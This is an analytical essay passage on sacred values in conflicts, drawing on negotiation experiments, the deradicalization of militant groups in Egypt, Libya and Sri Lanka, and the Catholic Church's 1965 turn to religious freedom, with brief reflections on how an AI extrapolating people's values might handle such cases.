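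These results are weaker evidence of willingness to share than they may seem. The article reports no fall in the students' support for violence after a symbolic concession, and the fall in the settlers' average support was statistically borderline. The researchers also measured hostility to a deal rather than acceptance of it, and a settler who no longer supports violence over a treaty may still vote against it.

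Still, the results suggest that b, the loss a tolerant claimant suffers by signing in the earlier bargaining example, can depend on what he is offered. He needed a share of 0.30 + b. Suppose b is 0.30, so he needs 0.60, and his rival offers 0.55. Adding a payment worth 0.10 would raise the offer to 0.65, which would be enough if b stayed the same. But if taking the payment would raise b to 0.45, he would need 0.75, and the offer would fall short by 0.10 instead of 0.05. An apology that lowered b to 0.20 would let him accept the original 0.55.

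People may find a payment insulting even if they don't hold the value sacred themselves. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013) report in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that offers of material benefits for giving up the right of return also backfired among Palestinians who did not consider it sacred. In a separate 2005 survey, described in *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011), Palestinians judged whether a dead suicide bomber's family could properly ask for compensation. The more money the family wanted, the less acceptable respondents found the request, whether or not they approved of suicide attacks. If a whole community shares such a taboo, a believer who changes his mind still can't safely take the money.

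### Taboo and tragic trades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why people react this way. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country is worth in money. In experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded with outrage to trades that put a price on a sacred value. They also tried to restore their own moral standing, which the researchers call moral cleansing. Raising the price doesn't help, because it makes the comparison with money more obvious.

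Yet Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept such trades when someone describes them differently. A taboo trade exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, while a tragic one gives up one sacred thing for another. Suppose a hospital director refuses a child an expensive operation. People will be appalled if he says he did it to save a million dollars, but they may pity him if he says he needed the money for another child's operation. Since hospitals usually spend what they save on other patients, both descriptions could be true.

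A leader can likewise describe giving up land either as a sale, such as trading a holy hill for a subsidy, or as a choice between two duties, such as giving up the hill to save his people's lives. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) gives the example of David Ben-Gurion, who accepted a partition that left Israel without Jerusalem because it gave the Jews a state. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat called his peace mission to Jerusalem "truly sacred".

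Offering a second sacred value in exchange isn't always enough to make people consider a trade, though. Sheikh and colleagues asked 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19 to imagine an Israeli invasion and a chance to make the pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Of those who held three central issues of the conflict sacred, 75 percent refused to consider going, compared with 61 percent of the others. Although the pilgrimage is a religious duty, most of the participants apparently thought they could postpone it.

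Describing a choice as tragic can also weaken restraints that are worth keeping. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos against particular weapons can stop restraining individual decision-makers when they conflict with other norms. A general might justify using poison gas to save lives by the same reasoning that lets a zealot give up a hill.

The symbolic concessions in the 2007 experiments don't quite fit Tetlock's categories, because a settler who hears that Palestinians have renounced the right of return isn't choosing between two of his own sacred values. Ginges and colleagues had predicted that people would mind a loss less if the other side suffered a similar one, and their 2011 review adds that the concessions seem to work by making people feel less humiliated. Greater trust doesn't seem to explain the effect, since participants who read the symbolic versions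 were no more confident that the deal would succeed.

### The price of an apology

In February 2007, some of the same researchers put similar questions to leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports that the leaders reacted much as the public had, except that they considered a symbolic concession necessary for serious negotiations but not enough for an agreement. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding, he replied more firmly, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He thought an apology important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

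Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he would seriously consider two states on the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to an independent state. He added conditions, including new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

An apology that costs no money can still require a side to give up something it holds sacred. Israeli recognition that the right of return was historically legitimate was one of the additions that softened refugees, but in an experiment with settlers it was part of the painful concession. Similarly, Palestinian recognition of the Jewish people's historic right to the land softened settlers but was a painful concession for students. When the recognition was mutual, settlers and refugees were both less hostile, which is encouraging because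 the two groups were reading nearly the same treaty from opposite sides.

But a leader who makes the first gesture takes a risk. Israel's prime minister Ehud Barak was ready to express regret for the refugees' suffering, and Atran and Axelrod wonder whether apologising was partly why he lost support. A grudging apology can also make matters worse. When the United States apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed a few wayward soldiers, many Arabs and Muslims dismissed the apology as insincere.

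Atran and Axelrod's best example of a successful gesture comes from 1951. Israel badly needed money, but it refused to discuss German compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then gave a speech that acknowledged the suffering but falsely claimed that most Germans had detested the crimes. Even this half-hearted statement was enough to begin a reconciliation, and Israel then accepted reparations.

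Other leaders ruled out recognition completely. In a 2009 interview quoted in *What Sustains Wars* (2025), Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, said he would never accept the existence of a state of Israel.

Hamas suggested a way to share the land without recognizing Israel. Its founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, offered a ten-year truce, or *hudna*, in return for a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza and Israel's withdrawal from all the territory it had captured in 1967. He said at various times that the sides could renew it for up to a hundred years. Such a truce would let a believer accept a share for a century without giving up his claim to the whole, much as Stalin indefinitely postponed the worldwide victory of communism. Many Israelis suspected that Hamas would use the truce to prepare an attack.

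### Do people mean what they tell researchers?

People give up nothing when they refuse an imaginary billion dollars. Some policymakers call the values behind such refusals "pseudo-sacred", because people with limited time and money have to make trade-offs whatever they claim. Atran and Axelrod reply with the example of the Lakota Sioux, a poor people who have angrily rejected hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills. In an experiment described in Sloman's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Timothy Ryan offered participants extra pay if they let the researchers donate to a lobby group that the participants opposed. Few of those with strong moral convictions accepted. The sums were presumably small, but those who refused gave up real money.

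It is harder to tell whether the leaders meant what they said, and the 2011 review concedes that there may have been some posturing. In October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Netanyahu, as prime minister, has since rejected a Palestinian state. These events don't show whether the two men were sincere in 2007, because nobody ever met their conditions. But it would be unwise to predict a government's conduct from its leaders' answers to a hypothetical question.

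The 2011 review lists similar harmful effects of material offers among Indonesian students at Islamic schools, Muslims in India asked about Kashmir, Hindus asked about the disputed mosque site at Ayodhya, and Iranians who held their country's nuclear programme sacred. Several of the same researchers worked on these studies, so the studies provide less independent confirmation than the number of countries suggests.

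### How fixed sacred values are

The Iranian case also shows that a value can become sacred fairly quickly. Sloman says that Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade people that a nuclear capability followed from the nation's right to autonomy. He also describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, in which some students read absolutist arguments on subjects such as gun ownership and the death penalty, and others read arguments about consequences. The absolutist arguments didn't change the students' opinions, but made them more likely to say that an issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. An AI adviser that borrowed a movement's rhetoric could therefore make its user less willing to bargain, even if what he wanted stayed the same.

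It may be harder to make a value less sacred. In a survey of 1,200 Palestinian adults, Sheikh and colleagues reminded some participants that other Palestinians strongly supported sovereignty over a future state's airspace and borders, or that Israelis opposed it. Reminded participants who didn't hold this sovereignty sacred ranked it about one place higher among eight values than a control group did. The reminders barely affected its rank among those who did hold it sacred, and had no clear effect on how many people held it sacred. But a short reminder is a weak test, and neither reminder included a reason to compromise.

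Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, told Atran and colleagues that most Israelis had stopped seeing rule over the West Bank as a matter of survival once the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised Israel. This was one man's impression, but if he was right, the recognition changed a view that argument alone might not have changed.

### What reflection might change

None of these studies gave people time to deliberate, so they can only suggest what reflection would do. People might discover that they already make trade-offs. In the survey of 1,200 Palestinians, 91 percent said that protecting the family was beyond compromise, 86 percent said the same of Palestinian rights over Jerusalem, and 78 percent of the right of return. Most of them must have held at least two of these values sacred. Anyone who does will eventually face, or at least imagine, a situation where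 he can't fully honour both. He may then realise that he would give up some of the land to keep his children alive, and that "never, whatever the benefit" was an exaggeration. He would then see the trade as tragic rather than taboo, without anyone having offered him money.

But he might decide that the land comes first. He might also care little about information that would change a bargainer's mind, such as the odds of winning. Ginges and Atran (2011), in *War as a moral imperative (not just practical politics by other means)*, found that people's judgments about deadly violence between groups were strikingly insensitive to how well it works. In one experiment about a hostage crisis, people continued to support negotiation only if it would save most of 100 hostages, but continued to support a military attack if it would save, on average, just one. If zealots think about war this way, learning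 that they would probably lose may not make them more willing to share.

Information about losses might have more effect if it concerned something else people cared about. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) reports that warnings of a threat to Israel's democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis, but it reports only partial support for the idea that information about losses helps resolve such conflicts.

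Atran and Axelrod report that Palestinians who thought political compromise violated sacred values were more willing to delay a suicide bombing for the sake of a sick father than to save a whole family, including the father. Their explanation is that caring for a sick father is a duty that can compete with the duty to fight, while delaying an attack to protect one's family from retaliation looks like cowardice. Someone who noticed this inconsistency in his own answers could remove it either by agreeing to delay the attack for the family too or by deciding that he should not have been willing to delay it for his father.

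## Militants who gave up violence in Egypt, Libya and Sri Lanka

Refusing a hypothetical peace deal has no consequences, but members of some armed movements have had to decide whether to keep fighting a real war. A fighter who lays down his weapons has disengaged, and if he also gives up the beliefs that justified using them, he has deradicalized. Fighters can disengage because they are tired, surrounded or well paid, so only deradicalization resembles the change of values that some people expect from reflection.

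Ashour (2008), in *A World Without Jihad?*, makes a similar distinction after interviewing militants and officials in several countries. His example of disengagement alone is Algeria's Islamic Salvation Army, which declared a ceasefire in 1997 and disbanded under a deal with the government but never argued that its violence had been wrong. The leaders of a more extreme movement in Egypt wrote roughly 25 books explaining why their violence had been wrong.

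### Egypt's Islamic Group

Al-Gamaa al-Islamiyya, or the Islamic Group, helped assassinate President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and fought an insurgency against his successor, Hosni Mubarak, in the 1990s. By the official count, the fighting between 1992 and 1996 killed 471 of the group's members, 401 members of the security forces, 306 Egyptian civilians and 97 tourists.

On 5 July 1997, a defendant in a military trial read out a ceasefire signed by six of the group's imprisoned leaders. It surprised everyone, including the government, which had not negotiated it. Several leaders abroad condemned the ceasefire, and some members in hiding never heard about it. That November, gunmen following an order that predated the ceasefire killed 58 tourists at Luxor. The leadership as a whole did not endorse the ceasefire until March 1999.

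The first four books appeared in January 2002. The leaders now argued that jihad is a means, not an end. They had fought to win the right to preach and to free about 2,000 imprisoned members, but by the mid-1990s the government had banned their preaching and was holding 20,000. They concluded that Islam forbade the fighting because it had damaged the cause it was meant to serve. They also criticised extremists who declare other Muslims to be unbelievers, and told members how to "order virtue" without violence or intimidation. In the 1980s, members had used force to stop women from singing and dancing at weddings. In 2005 Nagih Ibrahim, the group's main ideologue, published a new edition of his book *Inevitability of Confrontation* that criticised the original.

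The group gave up violence against the state, the excommunication of opponents and the forcible policing of vice. It still wanted an Islamic order, and in 2008 it still rejected democracy. Ashour adds that many deradicalized groups, including this one, remained hostile to equality for women and gay people. Members could still think that singing at weddings was sinful wherever it happened, but they no longer thought they were entitled to stop it by force, which was the change that mattered to their neighbours.

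The group's renunciation of violence also seems to have lasted. By April 2006, the number of members in detention had fallen from 15,000 to about 2,000, and Ashour found no violence by any of the thousands who had gone home. After a revolution removed Mubarak in 2011, the group could have fought a much weaker state, but it founded a political party and won seats in parliament. In June 2013, President Mohamed Morsi made one of its members governor of Luxor, but an outcry led the new governor to resign within about a week.

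### Why the members listened

Members of the group had heard the books' arguments before. Between 1988 and 1994, scholars from al-Azhar, the most prestigious school of Sunni learning, told them that Islam did not permit their violence. The members dismissed the scholars as allies of the government. When a well-known independent preacher said much the same, members threatened to beat him. Ashour counts at least 14 attempts to stop or limit the violence before the one that worked.

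Mamdouh Yusuf, a former head of the group's military wing, told an interviewer that he had heard the evidence before and rejected it, but that members accepted it from their leaders "because we know their history". The leaders had spent many years in prison, so nobody could easily accuse them of cowardice. The group had also taught its members that obeying their leaders was part of their faith. Yusuf was not convinced by the ceasefire at first, but he thought he had to follow it. He changed his mind after the leaders explained it to him in person. In 2002 they spent ten months touring Egypt's prisons, where they lectured, took hostile questions and talked to small groups in the cells.

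So 15,000 people gave up violence because a handful of men concluded that they should, and most of the others trusted those men. If an AI extrapolated a follower's values, it would have to decide whether to treat his trust in the sheikhs as a bias to correct or a commitment to respect. The result might be peaceful only if the AI respected that trust.

The case of al-Jihad, Egypt's second-largest armed group, shows how much it mattered who argued for giving up violence. Several of its commanders supported an end to violence from 1997, but none had authority over the other factions or enough religious training to rewrite the doctrine. The process stalled until 2007, when Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, a former leader whose books were standard reading for militants, wrote a new one recanting his old views. Most factions had followed him by early 2008. The main exception was Ayman al-Zawahiri's faction,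 which had joined al-Qaeda.

### Defeat, prison and rewards

Ashour attributes the changes to four causes: respected leaders, contact with other people, state repression, and inducements such as release from prison. Egypt's government began easing conditions for the Islamic Group's prisoners only in 1998 and released members in large numbers only from 2002, so inducements can't explain the 1997 ceasefire unless the leaders foresaw them. Inducements could more easily explain the books, since the government helped to publish them and freed their authors soon afterwards.

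Defeat could explain the ceasefire without any change of values. In the earlier bargaining example, a tolerant claimant with an even chance of winning needed 30 percent of the resources. If his chance falls to 10 percent and he would still lose the equivalent of 20 percent of the resources by fighting, the smallest share he will accept is −10 percent. He will therefore stop fighting even if he gets nothing, which is roughly what the group did in 1997.

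But militants interpreted the same failures through different assumptions, much as Nadia and Tom drew opposite conclusions from one arrest. By 1997, jihadist campaigns had failed in Algeria, Egypt and Libya. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Changing Face of the Jihadist Movement in Libya*, Osama bin Laden, Zawahiri and part of the Islamic Group concluded that these governments had survived because the West supported them, so they decided to attack the United States.

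Prison also had mixed effects, because the leaders later named repression as one reason they changed their minds, but cruelty delayed the discussion. Usama Hafiz had opposed violence since the 1980s, yet he rejected the ceasefire at first because conditions in his prison were brutal. Yusuf, who was malnourished and had kidney failure, feared that his followers would see his agreement as weakness or betrayal. Mahmoud Shu'ib, another commander, recalled that people had many doubts about the violence but kept them to themselves for the same reason.

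Prisoners were dying of disease and beatings, and their families were destitute. Yusuf reasoned that God would not have allowed this if He had been on their side, so the decision to fight must have involved a religious mistake.

The prisoners also met people they would have avoided outside. Saad Eddin Ibrahim, a sociologist and democracy activist who was also a political prisoner, said that the group's leaders first wanted to know why the world protested about his detention but not theirs. This led to discussions of democracy and human rights. The leaders never admitted that secular thinkers had influenced them, but Ashour finds traces of these discussions in their later books, which recommend dialogue between cultures and some uncertainty about one's own interpretations. Guards also put some members in cells with followers of even more extreme sects, who might have influenced them in the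 opposite direction, and the leaders worried about losing them.

### Libya's "Corrective Studies"

Libyan veterans of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan founded the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In August 2009, six of its leaders, all in prison, published a 417-page book that renounced their campaign. For *The Limits of Reconciliation* (2020), Fitzgerald and Badi interviewed most of the six, as well as officials of Gaddafi's government.

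Sami al-Saadi, the group's ideologue, said that "the root change in mentality" began in early 2004, when he and the group's leader, Abdelhakim Belhaj, were living in China. For once they were not constantly on the move, and they had time to think. Of the episodes in these cases, this one comes closest to unforced reflection. But the two men were fugitives whose campaign in Libya had failed and who had lost their refuge in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11. In March 2004, American and British intelligence helped deliver them to Gaddafi.

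The talks in prison began tentatively in late 2005, with Ali Sallabi, a Libyan theologian who had spent years in the same prison, as mediator. By his account, the leaders and officials met more than 60 times, on subjects from the constitution to the occupation of Iraq, and the prisoners could consult some 12,000 volumes, including the Egyptian group's new books. The leaders could also debate the revisions with their own members. Someone designing a long reflection might also want plenty of time, a large library and regular arguments with opponents, but would presumably exclude the solitary confinement and beatings that preceded the talks, and the state's power to execute the prisoners.

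In the early 1990s, Saadi had argued that armed jihad was a duty for every individual Muslim, partly because Muslim rulers had abandoned the faith. "Corrective Studies" instead describes jihad as a duty of the community, which no longer binds everyone once enough people perform it, and forbids revolt against Muslim rulers. It prohibits killing women, children, the elderly, priests and traders, and warns believers against judging who is really a Muslim. It still upholds the duty to fight non-believers who invade a Muslim country, and lists Palestine, Iraq and Afghanistan as places of jihad. The Combating Terrorism Center's *LIFG Revisions Posing Critical Challenge to Al-Qa`ida* called the book the most significant critique of al-Qaeda yet to come from jihadist circles. The book never mentions al-Qaeda by name, perhaps because its writers hoped to persuade the group's younger sympathisers.

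Critics said that prisoners will sign anything, and one former Libyan official pointed out that many of these men had been sentenced to death. Abdulwahab al-Qaid, one of the six, had spent seven years in solitary confinement. He replied that they had been rethinking their strategy for years.

Gaddafi's government freed the last of the six on 16 February 2011, as protests were spreading across the country. Former members soon joined the armed uprising under a new name, although their book had said that society must not take up arms even against an evil government. If they had stopped fighting only because they were losing, one would expect them to start again once their chances improved.

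Their conduct after Gaddafi fell is harder to explain this way. Weapons were available and the state was in ruins, yet several former leaders founded political parties, ran in elections and served in transitional governments. Some kept links with armed groups, as did many other Libyan politicians. Younger militants criticised the former leaders for taking part in democracy at all. Fitzgerald and Badi conclude that imprisonment was a major reason the book was written, but that the men who wrote it were already abandoning the jihadist worldview. They had agreed to end their jihad but not to stop opposing Gaddafi. If this is right, the ban on revolt was the least sincere part of the book, while their willingness to share power with other Libyans was real.

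### Former Tamil Tigers

The best-known study of deradicalization examined former members of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, and theology played no part in it. The Tigers fought from 1983 to 2009 for an independent Tamil state in part of Sri Lanka. After destroying the movement, the government detained its surviving fighters and put many of them through a rehabilitation programme that offered education, job training and psychological support. Hettiarachchi's *Sri Lanka Rehabilitation Programme* reports that officials regarded the detainees as citizens whom the Tigers' leaders had misled.

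The researchers who studied it were testing significance-quest theory, which holds that people need to feel they matter, and that violent movements attract those who feel insignificant by offering them a way to become heroes. If so, giving a former fighter another way to matter should reduce his extremism, even if no one refutes his ideology. Katsafanas similarly claims that fanatics cling to a creed because it holds their sense of self together, but significance-quest theory suggests that something else could more easily take the creed's place.

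*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) compared detainees who received the full programme with others who received a minimal version. After a year, extremism had fallen significantly among those with lasting opportunities to earn significance. According to the McCain Institute's summary, detainees felt less insignificant after rehabilitation, and this was associated with less support for extremism and less nostalgia for their time in the movement. In a second study, former detainees expressed less extreme views than other Tamils in the community.

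The second result is striking, because one would expect former fighters to be more extreme than their neighbours, but it is also easier to doubt than the first. Fighters who had been held by the army that defeated them had good reason to give reassuring answers about armed struggle, while their neighbours, who never went through the programme, may have felt freer to complain. The comparison with a minimal programme is less vulnerable to this problem because both groups were detainees, but those who received more rehabilitation also had more practice at judging which answers the authorities wanted.

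*Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, an article on the Tamil diaspora site Sangam, makes the more serious criticism that detainees suffered horrific abuse and that the programme reinforced many of the grievances behind the war. This account is very hard to reconcile with descriptions of classes and counselling, although some detainees could have experienced one and some the other. If people answered the surveys in fear, their answers may reflect that fear more than their opinions.

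Even if the detainees answered honestly, the study provides little evidence about totalizing values. The Tigers were demanding part of the island, so a Tamil could give up armed struggle and still want the same share as before. The results are more relevant to what keeps people attached to a violent cause. START, a terrorism research centre in the United States, reports that detained Tigers with a stronger need for certainty and closer ties to the organisation were more inclined to glorify and defend it. New facts could not correct either one, because neither is a belief about the world.

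### What the programmes achieve

Governments in many countries now run programmes for convicted or former extremists. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* began with 11,836 studies published up to 2019 and found only 17 that evaluated a programme well enough to include. On average, attempts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and less effective than attempts to help people leave a group and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities succeeded more often than religious instruction or online challenges to an ideology. The reviewers warn that the 17 studies had substantial weaknesses, but a check of research from 2020 to 2024 largely supported these conclusions.

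This may still be compatible with the Egyptian and Libyan cases, in which religious argument was central. A cleric whom the government hires to correct prisoners' theology is in the same position as the al-Azhar scholars, and his arguments may fail for the same reason theirs did. An AI adviser could know every argument the sheikhs used and still lack their standing. The experiments with conspiracy believers suggest that facts can persuade people even when the source lacks such standing, but none of the participants had sworn obedience to anyone.

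Other reviewers are also cautious. CREST's *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* found that most programmes report some benefit, but they measure it too differently for anyone to say which work best. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, examined interventions in prisons and found no study that met the highest scientific standard. It recommends extensive interviews and at least five years of follow-up, which researchers rarely manage. It accepts that there is good evidence for Sri Lanka's success, but notes that the programme followed a total military defeat and so might not work elsewhere. The newest review, *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025), covers people aged 19 or under outside the criminal justice system, a very different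 group from middle-aged commanders in solitary confinement.

A low reoffending rate would be good evidence of disengagement but poor evidence of deradicalization, because a former militant may avoid violence for the rest of his life only because the police are watching him. Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, also ask whether the public would find any rate acceptable, given the harm a single reoffender could do.

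### What idealized reflection would keep

These people changed under confinement, after long and exhausting wars, and often among new companions. Idealized reflection would remove some of these pressures. Nobody would beat the person reflecting, threaten to hang him or offer to release him for reaching the right conclusion. If such treatment was the main reason militants changed in Egypt and Libya, they might have kept their doctrines had they reflected in comfort. The Catholic Church, which revised its doctrine on religious freedom without first losing a war, would be a useful comparison.

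Fatigue is harder to classify. Most of the Libyan group's founders were in their twenties when they took up arms, and they published their revisions about two decades later. Ageing, the deaths of friends and the wish to see their families may have been part of what changed them. Philosophers who imagine someone reflecting for a thousand years seldom say whether he gets tired. An AI that extrapolates a 25-year-old militant's values by giving him endless time and undiminished energy may remove the fatigue that would have mellowed him.

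The same problem arises with companions. A solitary thinker with perfect information would have the Libyans' library, but no family visits and no opponent to talk with in person. If significance-quest theory is right, he would also need another way to matter before he could give up the cause, and learning more facts would not provide one. Letting people reflect together while they go on with their lives would keep more of what seems to have helped.

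Idealized reflection would certainly still include the time, the books and the arguments, and Saadi's account of his months in China gives some reason to think these matter. It would also include accurate information about the odds of victory, which was discouraging for the Islamic Group. But a movement that reflects before anyone has divided the future may not have lost anything yet, and may learn that it has a good chance of winning. The argument that jihad is forbidden when it harms Islam would then give it no reason to stop. Yusuf took his group's suffering as a sign that God did not approve of the war, and by the same reasoning a movement that was winning could conclude that He did.

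## The Catholic Church's acceptance of religious freedom

In 1864, Pope Pius IX condemned the view that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state. In 1965, the world's Catholic bishops, meeting in Rome for the Second Vatican Council, declared that everyone has a right to practise their religion without coercion. They still taught that Catholicism was the one true religion. Unlike the leaders of the militant groups in Egypt and Libya, they made this change as free men, after years of open argument.

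### When error had no rights

Pope Pius IX's *Syllabus of Errors* (1864) lists propositions that he considered false. They include the claims that church and state should be separate, that some Catholic countries had been wise to let immigrants worship publicly in their own way, and that the Pope should come to terms with "progress, liberalism and modern civilization". Gregory XVI had already called freedom of conscience a "madness" in 1832.

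Catholic theologians supported this position with a theory that Murray (1965) describes in detail in *The Problem of Religious Freedom*. The theory starts from the axiom that only truth has rights and error has none. Under it, nobody may force a sincere Protestant to become a Catholic, and he may bring up his children in his own faith. But he has no right to spread his beliefs or, on the stricter version, even to worship in public.

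Murray describes the theory's rule as "intolerance whenever possible" and tolerance "whenever necessary". The ideal, called the "thesis", was that Catholicism would be the state's only religion and the government would keep all others out of public life. The "hypothesis" allowed the government to tolerate other religions as a lesser evil where Catholics were a minority or repression would cause civil strife.

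A Catholic who followed this rule would accept a share only out of calculation. His Protestant neighbours could rely on his tolerance only while he was weak, so they would have good reason to worry about what he would do with more power.

### John Courtney Murray's argument

John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, wrote about church and state from 1945. In 1948, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *How the church turned toward religious freedom*, he began to argue that even a Catholic state has no duty to suppress heresy. By 1954, his superiors had forbidden him to publish more on the subject. Pope John XXIII, elected in 1958, was more open to debate and called the council. Murray's opponents kept him out of its first session, but Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York got him appointed as an expert before the second, in 1963. Murray helped write the third and fourth drafts of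 the declaration.

In *The Problem of Religious Freedom*, Murray presents his argument as one of two existing views, although it is largely his own. It starts from a historical change in which people in many countries came to see themselves as citizens with rights and to want constitutions that limited their governments. Murray considered this an advance in moral understanding and thought reason supported the demand for religious freedom that came with it.

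He then defined religious freedom narrowly, as immunity from coercion. Nobody may force a person to act against his conscience in religious matters or stop him from acting on it. This definition doesn't imply that all religions are equally true or that people owe God nothing, so a Catholic can grant a Protestant this freedom while thinking him badly mistaken.

Murray held that the state is only one part of society and that its job is to keep public order, meaning peace, commonly accepted morals and justice. Its officials have no authority to decide which religion is true, so they can't silence a man on the ground that his beliefs are false, even if they are.

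Defenders of the older theory already agreed that nobody may force another person to believe. Murray replied that people practise religion together, so a government that forbids public worship also coerces their consciences. He added that restrictions on worship had always ended up damaging freedom of conscience. He concluded that a government should intervene only when a religious practice seriously threatens public peace, public morality or other people's rights.

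The step about government is the easiest to resist. Cardinal Browne, a senior Vatican official, told the council that rulers can recognise the true religion and that protecting it is the greatest good they can do for their citizens. If rulers can recognise it, it is not obvious why they should ignore it in office. Murray appealed to a constitutional tradition that gives officials no such power, but Browne could prefer a different constitution.

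Murray also thought the limit on the state held "under today's conditions", now that people understood their own dignity better, and denied that it was an eternal law. This helped him explain why earlier popes had taught otherwise, but it made his conclusion depend on conditions that could change.

### The declaration of 1965

The bishops received the first draft in November 1963. In his introduction to the final text, *Religious Freedom*, Murray counts six printed versions, about 120 speeches, some 600 written comments and more than 2,000 suggested corrections, many of them identical. In 1964, the council's presidents postponed a vote because the latest draft was substantially new and there was no time to debate it. The delay infuriated the draft's supporters, although Murray later told Gaffney, in *Religious Liberty and Development of Doctrine*, that it had produced a clearer text and a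 stronger consensus.

The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* ("Of Human Dignity", 1965) bases the right to religious freedom on human nature. It argues that people have reason, free will and a duty to seek the truth about God, which they can't fulfil properly under coercion. Because the right comes from their nature and not their sincerity, even people who don't seek the truth keep it. A government may give one religion special recognition, but only if it also protects everyone else's religious freedom.

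The bishops could accept this argument and remain as certain of their faith as before. They could still think it bad for people to worship wrongly, but they now had a religious reason not to stop them. They were accepting a share on principle, and the principle applies in countries where Catholics are strong as well as where they are weak.

Opposition to the draft declaration on religious freedom fell from 224 bishops in a preliminary vote on 21 September 1965 to 70, out of nearly 2,400, in the final vote on 7 December. The bishops who dropped their opposition may not all have changed their minds about religious freedom. Conley, in *Religious Freedom as Catholic Crisis*, reports that the drafters, under Pope Paul VI's influence, made two late additions to reassure the minority. These affirmed that the "one true religion" subsists in the Catholic Church and that people and societies have a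 moral duty towards it.

### Development or reversal?

Supporters of the declaration presented it as a development of doctrine, an idea they took from the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman. On this view, the Church comes to understand its teaching better over time without contradicting it. Cardinal Shehan of Baltimore traced this development from Leo XIII, who defended the freedom of the Church, through Pius XI, who in 1937 affirmed a person's right to profess his faith, to Pius XII and John XXIII, who extended the idea.

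Murray told Gaffney that the question had changed. Nineteenth-century popes were fighting a European movement that treated the individual conscience as answerable to nobody and the state as all-powerful. Leo XIII also thought of a ruler as a father who had to protect "illiterate masses" from error. Once popes thought of people as citizens, the same concern for human dignity could lead them to a different conclusion.

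This explains some of the change, but Conley doubts it explains all of it. He asks how a freedom that popes had condemned as madness could grow naturally into a sacred right. Pius IX's condemnations also applied to Catholic liberals, who were not enemies of the Church. And the declaration's notes cite the early Church and popes from Leo XIII onwards, but largely skip the centuries in between, when popes approved the torture of heretics. Conley thinks the new teaching came partly from a two-century quarrel with liberal democracies, in which the Church eventually adopted something it had opposed.

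An earlier draft of the declaration included a paragraph about this history, but the drafters removed it after the bishops objected that it was too simple and put all the blame on the Church's opponents. Murray conceded that theologians still had to explain how the Church got from the *Syllabus* to the declaration.

Two scholars have since offered more precise explanations. Martin Rhonheimer accepts that the council contradicted earlier popes, but only about the role of the state. He thinks those popes wrongly assumed that the Church could defend the truth of Catholicism only if governments suppressed its rivals. In his view, the council corrected this mistake without changing the Church's teaching on faith and morals.

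Pink (2013), in *The Interpretation of Dignitatis Humanae*, denies that the 1965 declaration contradicted earlier doctrine. He argues that, under that doctrine, only the Church had its own authority to coerce people in religion, and only over the baptized. A Catholic king who legitimately punished heretics was acting as the Church's agent. On Pink's reading, the Church stopped authorizing states to do this in 1965 but did not give up its own authority, so he considers the declaration a change of policy.

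The evidence for his reading is better than one might expect. Leo XIII assigned authority over religion to the Church, not the state, and the 1917 code of church law still required states to help enforce church penalties. The bishops also wrote that religious freedom concerns "immunity from coercion in civil society" and leaves traditional doctrine about people's duties to the Church untouched. Pink adds in a later essay, *Dignitatis Humanae a Leonine Balancing Act* (2017), that the drafting commission explained the text to the bishops in much the same way before they voted.

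But the bishops also declared people immune from coercion by "any human power", and wrote that in religious matters "every manner of coercion on the part of men should be excluded". It would be odd to say this while reserving a power to have heretics punished. And if the right comes from human nature, it is hard to see how baptism could remove it. Pink could reply that the Church may still discipline its own members, as many organisations do, but expelling a member is very different from asking the police to arrest him.

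Rhonheimer's account therefore fits the text better. If he is right, the Church found that it had been mistaken, and it would need a reason to return to its old position. On Pink's account, it would only need to change its policy again.

### Archbishop Lefebvre's refusal

Marcel Lefebvre, a French archbishop, took part in the council's debates and rejected its conclusion. He argued that only the Catholic Church has a right to freedom in the proper sense, and that Catholics should decide how to treat each of the other religions according to the circumstances. He later founded the Society of Saint Pius X, a traditionalist group. In 1988 he consecrated four bishops against the Pope's orders, after which Rome declared him excommunicated. According to Rorate Caeli's *Discussing or Ignoring Thomas Pink's Interpretation of Dignitatis Humanae* (2015), religious liberty was still one of the hardest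 doctrinal issues between the society and Rome.

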